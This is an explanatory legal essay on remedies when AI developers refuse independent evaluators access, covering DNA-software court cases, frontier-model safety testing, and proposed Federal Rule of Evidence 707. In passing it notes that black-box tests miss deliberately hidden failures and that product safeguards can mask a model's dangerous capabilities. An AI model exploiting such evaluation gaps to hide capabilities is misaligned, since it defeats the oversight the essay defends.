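# Legal remedies when an independent evaluator is refused access to an AI system

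## Refused access, reliance and the available remedies

Outside testing is one of the main ways to check whether an AI system works as its maker claims, but the company that built the system usually decides who gets the access that testing requires. A court, public authority, regulator or customer may still rely on the system's output, or on the company's own statement that the system is safe, after the company has refused a tester access. Possible legal responses range from a note on the record to the dismissal of a case, and there is no settled view about which one fits.

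An independent evaluator is a tester, auditor or expert who is outside the developer's control and has no stake in the result. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, is the company or body that built the system and controls its code, data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The relying party is whoever uses the result to make a decision. The result can be an output in a particular case, such as a DNA match statistic, or a claim about performance, such as that a model cannot help anyone build a bioweapon.

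### Who tests from outside, and with what access

In litigation, the evaluator is usually an expert witness hired by one side. The expert is still independent if the developer has no control over the work and the fee does not depend on the verdict. Outside the courts, some evaluators are public bodies. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Other evaluators are private research organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, or academics working on their own behalf.

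Most evaluators put questions or scenarios to a system and analyse the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure what the system can do, others look for bad behaviour, and a few examine the company's safety procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for something closer to a financial audit, in which outsiders use non-public information to verify a developer's safety claims. It finds that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that do give outsiders access also tend to choose them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes Anthropic and OpenAI choosing who reviews their models, which casts some doubt on the reviewers' independence.

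With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the internals, such as source code, weights or activations (the intermediate values a network computes while processing an input). Several grades of access lie between the two. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts source code in a separate category with training data and documentation, but it makes sense to count it as white-box here because court disputes are so often about source code.

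How much access an evaluator needs depends on what they want to find out. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says that inputs and outputs may be enough to detect unlawful discrimination. Commenters told the agency that evaluators need much more to assess the damage a malicious user could do with an advanced model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. Casper and colleagues stress that nobody with black-box access can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so ordinary test sets miss rare failures and deliberately hidden ones.

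### What counts as a refusal

The simplest kind of refusal is an outright denial of access. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court denied a defendant the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) counts 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over that program's source code. The court declined to compel disclosure in 21 of them. Outside the courts, Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for pre-release testing, though it gave access to similar US organisations, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic launched the model on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only.

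Delay can have the same effect. Later that September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* dates the launch of the models to 22 September. AISI regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. That is a short time in a lawsuit, but a test meant to inform a release decision cannot do so if the model is released before the evaluator regains access.

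The episode also makes it harder to say who refused access, which anyone seeking to penalise a refusal has to know, because the request came from a government. Accounts of the earlier Mythos 5.1 decision conflict on the same point. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes it to a White House order, whereas ITPro, writing at the time, found no confirmed reason.

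More often, the developer grants access but gives too little. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and that it selects the staff Apollo may interview.

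A sensible working rule is that partial access on terms like these counts as a refusal only when it leaves the evaluator unable to answer the question at issue. Evaluators can sometimes answer it without the model's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that extra data or computing power can substitute for model access in some audits.

Contract terms can have the same effect as an explicit refusal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none fully protected outside safety researchers. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this research, so a researcher who went ahead risked a ban or a lawsuit. Other contracts allow testing but restrict publication, which is little better than no test for customers who never see the findings. Reuters saw one contract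 that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Not every refusal is wrongful. Developers have trade secrets to protect, and a leak of the model or of a method for defeating its safeguards could do real damage. In US federal criminal cases, *Fed. R. Crim. P. 16*, the rule on pre-trial disclosure, allows a court to deny, restrict or defer an inspection for good cause.

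### Three settings of reliance

The most remedies are available when a court relies on an output as evidence, because the other side has a recognised right to contest the evidence and a judge is already in charge of the case and can issue orders. These remedies are weaker when the developer is not a party to the case, which is often so. For example, a police laboratory buys its software from a company, and Cen and colleagues note that a company in this position has stronger protection against compelled access than a plaintiff or defendant would.

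When a public authority uses a tool to make a decision about a person, that person usually has to challenge the decision after it is made and may first have to prove that the tool mattered. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), immigration officers had used Chinook, software that displays applicants' information in condensed form. The authorities described it as a mere interface. The court accepted that the officer's reasoning was unfettered and did not grant access to the spreadsheets, the officers' working notes or a related risk indicator. Officials had been deleting the spreadsheets daily, so an order to produce them would have come too late.

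In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentencing judge's use of a proprietary risk score called COMPAS, even though the defendant could not examine how the algorithm calculated risk. The court reasoned that he could check the inputs and challenge the score itself.

Usually, when a regulator or customer relies on a developer's safety claim, there is no lawsuit and the evaluator has no right to test anything. The reliance is also harder to see, because when a customer signs a contract, an insurer sets a premium, or a regulator decides not to act on a product, nobody records that the decision depended on an untested claim.

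### Prejudice

Prejudice is the harm a refusal does to a party's ability to contest the result, or to the soundness of the decision. Either harm can occur without the other. A defendant who may not examine the DNA software loses the chance to contest it, but the verdict may still be sound if the software is accurate. If a regulator accepts a false safety claim after a refusal, the decision is unsound even though no party lost a right to argue.

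American appeal courts use a narrower test when they decide whether to overturn a conviction. In a passage of *U.S. v. Mendoza-Paz* (2002) that the legal-research vendor Alexi reproduces, the Ninth Circuit required a likelihood that the verdict would have been different if the government had complied with its disclosure duties. The court expressly rejected asking whether the verdict would have been different without the evidence altogether.

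The choice of comparison can determine whether a defendant is able to show prejudice. If a conviction rests entirely on a DNA statistic, the jury would acquit without it, so a comparison with exclusion would always show prejudice. The Ninth Circuit's comparison requires the defendant to show, without having inspected anything, that an inspection would probably have turned up something that changed the jury's mind. Cen and colleagues use the term "Catch-22" for a similar problem at the earlier stage, when a party is still asking for access.

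### The remedies

The table runs roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Remedy | What it does | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the refusal | Tells the relying party that an evaluator asked and the developer declined | A court, agency or regulator; evaluators and developers can also volunteer it |
| Order to give access | Compels the developer to allow the test, often under a protective order limiting who sees secret material | A court, or a regulator with inspection powers, such as the European Commission under the EU AI Act |
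| Postponement | Holds up the trial, decision or release until the evaluator has finished | A court for a trial, an agency for its own decision, a regulator for a release if statute allows |
| Reduced weight | Lets the result count, but for less | Whoever makes the decision: judge, jury, official or customer |
| Adverse inference | Permits the conclusion that the withheld material would have hurt the refuser | A judge, or a jury on the judge's instruction |
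| Exclusion | Keeps the result out of the decision | A court for evidence; an agency or customer for its own decisions |
| Fine | Makes the refuser pay | A regulator with statutory power, or a court whose order the refuser disobeyed |
| Withdrawal from the market | Stops the developer supplying the system | A regulator with statutory power |
| Dismissal of the case | Ends the claim or prosecution | A court |

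A single judge can often choose among several of these remedies. In *United States v. Maturino-Renteria*, the Fifth Circuit quoted Rule 16's list of remedies for a party's failure to disclose. The court may order the inspection, grant a continuance (a postponement), prohibit the party from introducing the undisclosed evidence, or make any other just order. The choice is discretionary and, according to the Ninth Circuit passage, a breach of the rule does not by itself require exclusion.

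Courts and contracts already provide for disclosure. The *Loomis* court required any pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge in writing that, among other things, the method is proprietary. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI, under which Apollo may not publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish the point independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

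The ranking is only rough. Excluding the only evidence that ties a defendant to a crime ends the prosecution just as dismissal does, and a modest fine might have little effect on a large developer. An adverse inference works well only when whoever refused access is a party to the dispute. If an outside company refused, the inference penalizes a party who may have wanted the test to go ahead.

### Two hypothetical cases

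**The DNA case.** Police recover a sample containing DNA from several people. A laboratory runs it through proprietary software, which reports a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_p)}{P(E \mid H_d)}$$

Here $E$ is the DNA data, $H_p$ is the hypothesis that the defendant contributed to the sample, and $H_d$ is the hypothesis that an unknown, unrelated person did. The software reports a ratio of one million, meaning that the data are a million times more probable if the defendant contributed. This does not mean that the odds of guilt are a million to one. Little else connects the defendant to the scene.

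The defence expert, who is qualified and will sign a protective order, asks to read the source code and run the program on samples of known composition. The developer, which is not a party to the case, refuses both requests, saying they threaten its trade secrets. It points to published validation studies, most of them written by its own staff, which tested accuracy on cases where the true answer is known.

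Those details resemble real cases. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court that granted access to TrueAllele observed that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies before the court. The worry about source code also has a precedent. Cen and colleagues describe an audit of FST, another DNA program, that found it dropped certain weakly informative locations on the genome. The documentation did not mention this, and later work showed that dropping them overstated the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had the code only because a court had ordered its release.

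In the release case, a developer announces that its new model passed a dangerous-capability test because it scored below the level at which it would give a novice serious help in making a pathogen. Before release, a qualified outside evaluator asks for several weeks with the model, under a confidentiality agreement, to check the claim. The developer refuses and releases the model on schedule. Relying on the announcement, a regulator takes no action and a large customer buys access.

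The evaluator can test the public version afterwards, but that is a poor substitute. Charnock and colleagues explain that safeguards on a released product can hide the underlying model's capabilities, and that query limits may leave too few results for statistical confidence. When a filter blocks a dangerous answer, the evaluator learns that the filter worked that time, but very little about what the model could answer without it. The most worrying error is a false negative, in which the developer's test missed a dangerous capability.

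### Where the consequence should fall

The disagreement is about whether the consequence of a refusal should fall on the result, on the refuser, or on neither.

If the remedy applies to the result, the relying party must ignore or discount a result that no outsider could test, though there is disagreement about whether it should always do so or only on proof of prejudice. This directly protects the defendant in the DNA case, but the prosecution bears the consequences of the software company's decision. The remedy achieves less in the release case, because the model stays on sale even if a regulator disregards the announcement.

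Fines and market withdrawal penalize the company that refused access, so they suit the release case far better. They do not help a defendant whom a jury has already convicted on the untested statistic, and they are hard to justify where the company had good grounds to refuse or was following a government's request.

The remaining option is to make the refusal public without penalizing it, and let judges, officials and buyers draw their own conclusions. This costs little and exposes no secrets, but it depends on those people understanding what the refusal means and being free to act on it. A juror who hears the figure "one million" may be unable to do either.

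## Why courts exclude evidence

When a court excludes evidence, the jury never sees it. American courts do this for several different reasons. A judge may want to discourage illegal searches, may doubt that a method works, may want to punish a party for hiding something, or may find that the other side had no way to check a document against its source. Each reason has its own conditions and exceptions, so the case for excluding a closed system's output depends a great deal on which reason applies.

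### Deterring official misconduct

In 1957, police in Cleveland forced their way into Dollree Mapp's home while looking for someone wanted for questioning about a bombing. They found books and pictures that counted as obscene under Ohio law, and an Ohio court convicted her of possessing them. The prosecution never produced a warrant. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that state courts may not admit evidence from an unconstitutional search, a rule that already bound federal courts. The Court reasoned that police have less incentive to search illegally if they cannot use what they find, and that courts should not benefit from lawbreaking. Later decisions rely almost entirely on the first reason, deterrence.

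In *United States v. Leon* (1984), police found drugs while searching under a warrant that a judge had signed. Courts later decided that the officers had not given the judge good enough grounds, but the Supreme Court let the prosecution use the drugs. It reasoned that the officers had reasonably trusted the warrant, so excluding the drugs would not deter misconduct. The Court kept exclusion for worse cases, such as when an officer lies to get the warrant. *Herring v. United States* (2009) narrowed the rule again, to police conduct that is deliberate enough for exclusion to deter and culpable enough to justify losing the evidence.

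The rule in *Mapp* does not apply when the prosecution relies on DNA software that the defence may not inspect, because the constitutional limit on searches binds only the government and the developer is a private company. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen, because no official had taken part in the theft. A developer that withholds its source code has usually broken no law, and sometimes a court has approved the refusal, as the California appeals court did in *Chubbs*.

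The good-faith exception from *Leon* further weakens the defendant's argument for exclusion by analogy to illegal searches. A prosecutor who relies on a widely used program, and who follows a judge's ruling that the code is a trade secret, has behaved about as well as the Burbank officers did in *Leon*. I see no good answer to this objection in the ordinary DNA case.

Search cases differ most from closed-software cases in whether the evidence is known to be accurate. The books in Mapp's house were exactly what the prosecution claimed. A court that suppresses such evidence knowingly gives up accurate proof to protect a right, which helps explain why judges keep adding exceptions. With closed software, the complaint is that nobody outside the company knows whether the number it produces is right. Excluding that number might keep out a correct answer or an incorrect one, and the search cases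 don't help a court tell which.

Deterrence is still somewhat relevant. A developer may not care much about one verdict, but it does care about selling to police laboratories. Laboratories would stop buying its software, but only if many courts regularly excluded the results. The analogy is also closer when officials cause the refusal themselves, for example when a police laboratory signs a contract that forbids outside testing, because exclusion would then penalize people who could have acted differently.

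### Unreliability

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. The leading case on it, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), concerned two children born with serious birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The lower courts rejected the families' experts because their methods were not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that the judge must instead decide whether the method is scientifically valid and fits the facts. Relevant factors, none of them decisive, include whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the field accepts it.

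Under the current text of Rule 702, whoever offers the testimony must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the testimony will help the judge or jury;
- it rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- it applies those methods reliably to the case.

The rule's text did not state the standard of proof until 2023. Before then, many courts left these questions to the jury as matters of how much weight to give the evidence, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

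Because the burden is on the party offering the evidence, a refused evaluation can hurt that party even if nobody proves an error. In the DNA case, the prosecution has the developer's own validation studies and not much else. Suppose those studies compared 300 people who had not contributed with the mixtures, and the program never wrongly included one. If the true rate of false inclusion is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is

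$$(1-p)^{300},$$

which is about 5% when $p$ is 1%. So a perfect score on 300 tests cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a false inclusion rate of nearly one in a hundred.

A likelihood ratio is not an error rate, but it implies a limit on one. If the program is sound, no more than one in a million unrelated people should get a ratio of a million or higher. Three hundred comparisons are far too few to test that properly. They are also weak evidence of how the program handles mixtures unlike those in the studies, which the defence expert's own samples could help to test. Reading the code could expose faults that no sample happened to trigger, such as the FST program's undocumented dropping of some locations on the genome.

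Unreliability is therefore a much better reason than deterrence for excluding evidence when access is refused, but it does not make exclusion automatic. A closed program may be accurate, and a judge will admit its results if satisfied by other evidence that they are reliable. Results from a program that anyone may inspect can also fail Rule 702. The *Daubert* court also thought that cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions were the normal answer to weak but admissible expert evidence. These safeguards are less reassuring when neither the opposing party nor the only witness, an analyst who ran the software, has seen the code.

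### Sanctions for failing to disclose

Courts also exclude evidence because a party withheld something it had a duty to hand over. In civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(c)(1) bars a party from using information or a witness that it failed to disclose as the rules require, unless the failure was substantially justified or harmless. In addition to exclusion or instead of it, the judge may tell the jury about the failure, order the party to pay the costs it caused, or impose other sanctions, such as treating disputed facts as proved, pausing the case or dismissing it.

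Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16(d)(2) has no such default. The judge may choose among the remedies described earlier, from a postponement to exclusion.

Under both rules, the withholding itself is the ground for a sanction, so the judge need not find that the evidence is unreliable. This could help someone refused an evaluation, but only where there has been a breach of duty. Rule 16 requires the government to let the defence inspect relevant items in the government's possession, custody or control. In the DNA case, the laboratory has permission to run the program but has never held the source code, so the prosecution has hidden nothing. The defence can ask the judge for a subpoena ordering the company to produce the code, and the company risks being held in contempt if it refuses. Even then, the prosecution would not have broken its own disclosure duties, and punishing it for the company's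 defiance would need a different justification.

The fit is far better when the developer is a party to the lawsuit. Suppose someone harmed by the model in the release case sues, and the developer uses its dangerous-capability test as a defense. The plaintiff can ask to have an expert inspect the model and, if the developer refuses, can ask the judge to order the inspection. If the developer disobeys the order, it faces much the same sanctions under another part of Rule 37. The judge could reasonably bar the developer from relying on a test that it will not let anyone repeat.

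The exceptions in Rule 37(c)(1), for failures that are justified or harmless, are a useful guide to what a fair sanction should allow for. A developer that had a real security concern and had offered a supervised inspection could plausibly argue that its refusal was justified. The exception for harmless failures again raises the question of prejudice, but with a burden of proof more favorable to the person denied access. Federal courts generally expect the party that failed to disclose to show that the failure was harmless, whereas under the Ninth Circuit's test for overturning a conviction, the defendant must show that disclosure would probably have changed the verdict.

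### Sources the other side could not check

When records are too bulky to go through in court, Federal Rule of Evidence 1006 lets a party prove their contents with a summary, chart or calculation, but the party must make the originals or copies available for the other side to examine. For example, an accountant can present a one-page table drawn from 40,000 invoices if the opponent has a chance to examine the invoices. In *Air Safety v. Roman Catholic Archbishop of Boston* (1996), a federal appeals court treated access to the underlying documents as an absolute right, even if the opponent had not asked for them earlier in the case.

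Rule 1006 is the closest match to what the DNA defendant wants to argue, because it makes access to the underlying records a condition of using a summary. Neither Rule 702 nor the search cases do this. Under Rule 1006, the other side's lack of access is a good reason to exclude a summary, even if they find no mistake in it and accuse no one of misconduct.

Rule 1006 does not cover DNA software, because a likelihood ratio is an inference, not a summary of documents. The defence in a DNA case can often get the laboratory's data, the equivalent of the invoices, but it lacks the method of calculation. Redoing the program's calculations, unlike redoing an accountant's sums, requires knowing the choices built into the code. If anything, that makes the reasoning behind the rule more compelling here, although a judge would have to extend the rule well beyond its text.

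The prosecution can reply by analogy to a neighbouring rule, Rule 1004, which allows other proof of a document's contents when no available judicial process can obtain the original. On this argument, a prosecutor who cannot get the code from an outside company should not lose the evidence. I find this reply weaker when a court could have ordered an inspection and chose not to, because the court's own decision is then the obstacle.

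Hearsay law and the right to confront witnesses protect a similar interest when the source is a person. According to Furman, the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that a prosecution expert had violated the defendant's confrontation right by relaying another analyst's statements to the jury as the basis for an opinion. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such statements without repeating them. But Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

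### Proposed Rule 707

The committee saw a gap in Rule 702, which applies to expert testimony, because a party might avoid the rule by not calling an expert. The party could instead offer an AI system's output with a certificate that the document is authentic, or call a witness who, in Furman's phrase, merely "pressed the button". The UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the example of a malpractice case in which one side presents an AI system's diagnostic report concluding that the doctor missed something. Another doctor who gave that opinion in court would have to satisfy Rule 702.

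After two years of study, the committee voted eight to one to publish a new rule for comment. The comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025). The published version applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same evidence would have had to meet them when given by a witness. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

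Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 comments in the agenda for its May meeting. The agenda also included letters from the Justice Department and the federal public defenders.

Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" in the proposed rule was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group, objected that the term covered technologies that are not AI. The group also feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Others had a similar worry, that a rule about AI evidence presented without an expert might seem to permit parties to go without one. Some opponents thought the rule was premature. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association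 replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Another dispute was whether a standard written for people suits machines. One submission to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for its 15 January hearing argued that judges should not have to adapt terms meant for human expertise to models and algorithms. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee as its Reporter, resisted a separate standard because experts often rely on AI output themselves, so the same evidence could face two different tests.

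The committee considered several redrafts on 7 May 2026 and settled on one that differs from the published version in a few important ways.

| | Published, August 2025 | Redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Machine-generated, except from simple scientific instruments | A product of "artificial intelligence", which the rule defines |
| Reliability standard | Refers to Rule 702(a)–(d) | Writes out the four requirements in the rule itself |
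| Expert to establish reliability | No requirement in the text | Ordinarily required, with an exception |
| Notice to the other side | Discussed only in the accompanying note | A condition of admission |

The definition, from a 2020 statute, covers a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. DNA software probably qualifies, but a developer could argue that its program is ordinary statistical software. The term "machine-generated" would have covered the program either way. The redraft also leaves out facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof.

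The committee compromised on whether to require experts. Some commenters wanted an expert in every case, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The redraft ordinarily requires the party offering the evidence to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances," the judge may accept other proof that the output is based on sufficient data and reliable methods.

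Although the rule covers evidence offered without an expert, a party may need one only when the judge decides whether to admit the output. The party could then show the jury the output without calling the expert again. The committee recognised that this would leave nobody to cross-examine, so its draft Committee Note, which explains the rule, suggests warning jurors that machine output can be wrong.

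The notice requirement sets no fixed number of days. A party that intends to offer the evidence must tell the other side early enough to give it "a fair opportunity to meet it". Early notice helps a defendant who needs an outside evaluator because it leaves time to ask for access, but it does not oblige anyone to grant access.

### Access in the draft Committee Note

Under the draft Note to the rule, a judge will usually consider, among other things, whether entities independent of the developer have evaluated the system and "whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system". The committee gave "meaningfully available research licenses" as an example. A licence that forbids the holder to publish unfavourable results would presumably count for little, though the draft does not settle that.

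Access is therefore a factor in deciding whether the output is reliable, but it is not a condition of admission. The notice provision makes evidence admissible "only if" the party has given notice, and the rule has no similar wording about access. The committee put access in the Note, in a list of what an analysis will usually involve "among other things", and a committee note explains a rule without adding requirements to it.

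Suppose a university laboratory has a research licence for the DNA program and has tested it thoroughly on mixtures like the one in the case, but the developer refuses access to this defendant's expert. The refusal counts against the prosecution, but the independent study probably outweighs it, and the judge could properly admit the program's result. If access were a condition of admissibility, the judge would have to exclude the result. In the DNA case as originally described, where the developer refused access and most of the studies were in-house, the refusal matters much more because the prosecution has little other evidence that the program works.

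The list also says that the judge should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances close enough to the case at hand, what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. Another factor is whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, including the kind of information a human expert would have to disclose. Refusing access to an evaluator could leave the prosecution weak on several of these factors.

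But the draft also offers a way around secrecy. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can still overcome this by having an expert describe how the system learned and producing evidence such as validation studies that show a low error rate. This is sensible for large neural networks, because their weights may reveal little even to an expert who has them. But it also means that good validation can make up for a lack of white-box access, so it is very important that the people doing the validation are independent.

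The redraft would not force an outside developer to hand over its source code or training data. But if the developer refuses, the party offering the output runs a greater risk of having it excluded.

Draft Rule 707 would help a person denied access by requiring the party that offers a system's output to prove from the start that it is reliable. The committee's other AI draft, Rule 901(c), covers deepfakes, which are recordings or images fabricated with AI. Under that rule, the party objecting to an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it fake. Only then would the other side have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could make the first showing if the best fakes are undetectable. A defendant who had to produce evidence of a software fault before seeing the software would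 face a similar problem.

However, the rule would have limited reach. In the DNA case, the laboratory would normally call an analyst who qualifies as an expert, so Rule 702 would apply instead of Rule 707. A defence lawyer could argue that judges should also consider access under Rule 702, since the committee wanted the two standards to match, but the Note would not require judges to do so. The rule would also bind only federal courts, and *Chubbs*, *Pickett* and *Loomis* were all state cases. States often copy the federal evidence rules, so an official note about evaluator access could have had some influence in state courts.

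### The rule stalls

The committee decided on 7 May not to seek another round of comment on the redraft. It wanted technology experts and lawyers who work with AI to examine the draft first, partly to find out whether any amendment was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated a week later that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, describes the meeting as a chance to ask whether the drafts on AI output and deepfakes were needed. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts' account of the meeting, reports that the panellists discussing Rule 707 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software.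 So replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" had not solved the problem of definition.

Much of the press coverage was about deepfakes. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo* reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta that fabricated video is hard for both people and software to detect. Furman said courts had not yet seen many such cases. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. The survey figure does not measure how often parties rely on acknowledged AI output that their opponents cannot test, though it is sometimes offered as a reason to wait on AI rules generally.

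Baker Botts described the committee as apparently split and reported no vote on Rule 707. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. I found no formal decision to abandon the rule. For now, federal judges have to apply the existing rules when an evaluator is refused access. At most, a lawyer could cite the draft language on access in an argument about reliability under Rule 702.

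## The case for barring reliance after a refusal

Draft Rule 707 would have made access one of several factors in a judge's decision. A stricter rule would bar everyone from relying on an AI system's results if its developer refuses access to a qualified independent evaluator. The person who wanted the test would not have to prove that the system made a mistake, that anyone behaved badly, or that an inspection would have changed the outcome. Few people defend this rule without qualification, but US regulators have long applied something close to it to laboratory studies, and several states apply a version of it to breath tests.

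### Who bears the cost of not knowing

The best argument for the rule is that the developer controls the information needed to prove a fault. In the DNA case, the defence expert may suspect that the program mishandles mixtures from close relatives. She cannot show this without examining the code or running her own test samples, and the developer has refused to allow either. If the court requires proof of a fault before it applies the rule, she has no way to provide it.

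*Code of Silence* (2017), by law professor Rebecca Wexler, describes how Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly spotless record, was denied parole after COMPAS rated him high-risk. He found what he believed was a wrong answer on his questionnaire, but because COMPAS's weights were secret, he couldn't show how much it had changed his score.

A flat rule also gives the developer a strong reason to say yes. Suppose reliance on the result is worth $V$ to the developer and an inspection costs it $c$, including the risk of a leak. There is a probability $q$ that the inspection finds a fault serious enough to end reliance. If the developer refuses, it keeps a share $w$ of the value, because courts and buyers still give the result some credit. A developer that cares only about money will then allow the inspection when

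$$(1-q)V - c > wV.$$

Suppose the result is worth \$10 million to the developer ($V$), an inspection costs it \$1 million ($c$), and the chance that the inspection finds a fault is 20% ($q$). Allowing the inspection is then worth \$7 million on average. If a refusal reduces the result's value by only a fifth, refusing is worth \$8 million, so the developer refuses. A flat rule sets $w$ to zero, which makes refusing worth nothing, so the same developer allows the inspection. A developer that is almost certain its product is faulty will still refuse, but then nobody relies on the product.

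This reasoning is weaker when the developer gains little from any one case, as in a single DNA trial. It also fails when keeping the secret matters more than relying on the system, as the FBI decided in a case described below.

The rule is also fairly simple to apply. A judge must decide whether the request was reasonable and whether the developer refused it. Nobody has to estimate what an inspection might have found, or how much a jury should discount a likelihood ratio of one million because the defence never saw the code. There is no accepted way to calculate that discount.

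Barring reliance after a refusal would exclude some sound evidence. If 95% of the results from closed programs are correct, a flat bar would exclude 19 correct results for every wrong one. The loss is often smaller than that ratio suggests, because barring one program's output doesn't bar the underlying sample. A DNA laboratory could run the same data through EuroForMix, whose source code is public. That might delay the prosecution, but it would rarely defeat it unless the second program disagreed with the first.

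But sometimes there is no substitute, and sometimes the evidence helps the accused. TrueAllele's analysis of old DNA mixtures helped free Darryl Pinkins in 2016, after about 24 years in an Indiana prison for a rape he did not commit. A rule barring every result from a closed program would have excluded that analysis. Limiting the bar to results offered against the accused would solve this problem, and the distinction has a decent justification because the constitutional right to a fair criminal trial belongs to the defendant.

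### What the advocates have asked for

Supporters of the rule are most likely to cite writers who mostly want a milder remedy. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argues that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases, calling it "ahistorical, harmful to defendants, and unnecessary to protect the interests of the secret holder." Her preferred remedy is disclosure under a protective order. Exclusion would matter only if a developer still refused. Her reasoning supports exclusion in that case, because a company that has turned down a protective order can no longer claim that unprotected disclosure was its only alternative to secrecy.

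Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, object to the secrecy and to models too complicated for anyone to follow. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), they propose that in criminal justice "the presumption should be in favor of glass box AI", meaning systems that people can fully understand. The government could overcome the presumption only with strong evidence.

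Garrett and Rudin's main contribution to the case for a bar is their answer to the worry that courts would lose evidence. Judges often assume that closed or complex systems are more accurate, so that insisting on openness means accepting more mistakes. Garrett and Rudin argue that this trade-off mostly does not exist for the data that courts and police use. Rudin had earlier worked on a model that uses a few if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences to predict re-arrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS does. If open tools are as good as closed ones, a court gives up very little by refusing the closed ones. The argument doesn't carry over to the release case, because nobody knows how to build a glass-box version of a frontier language model.

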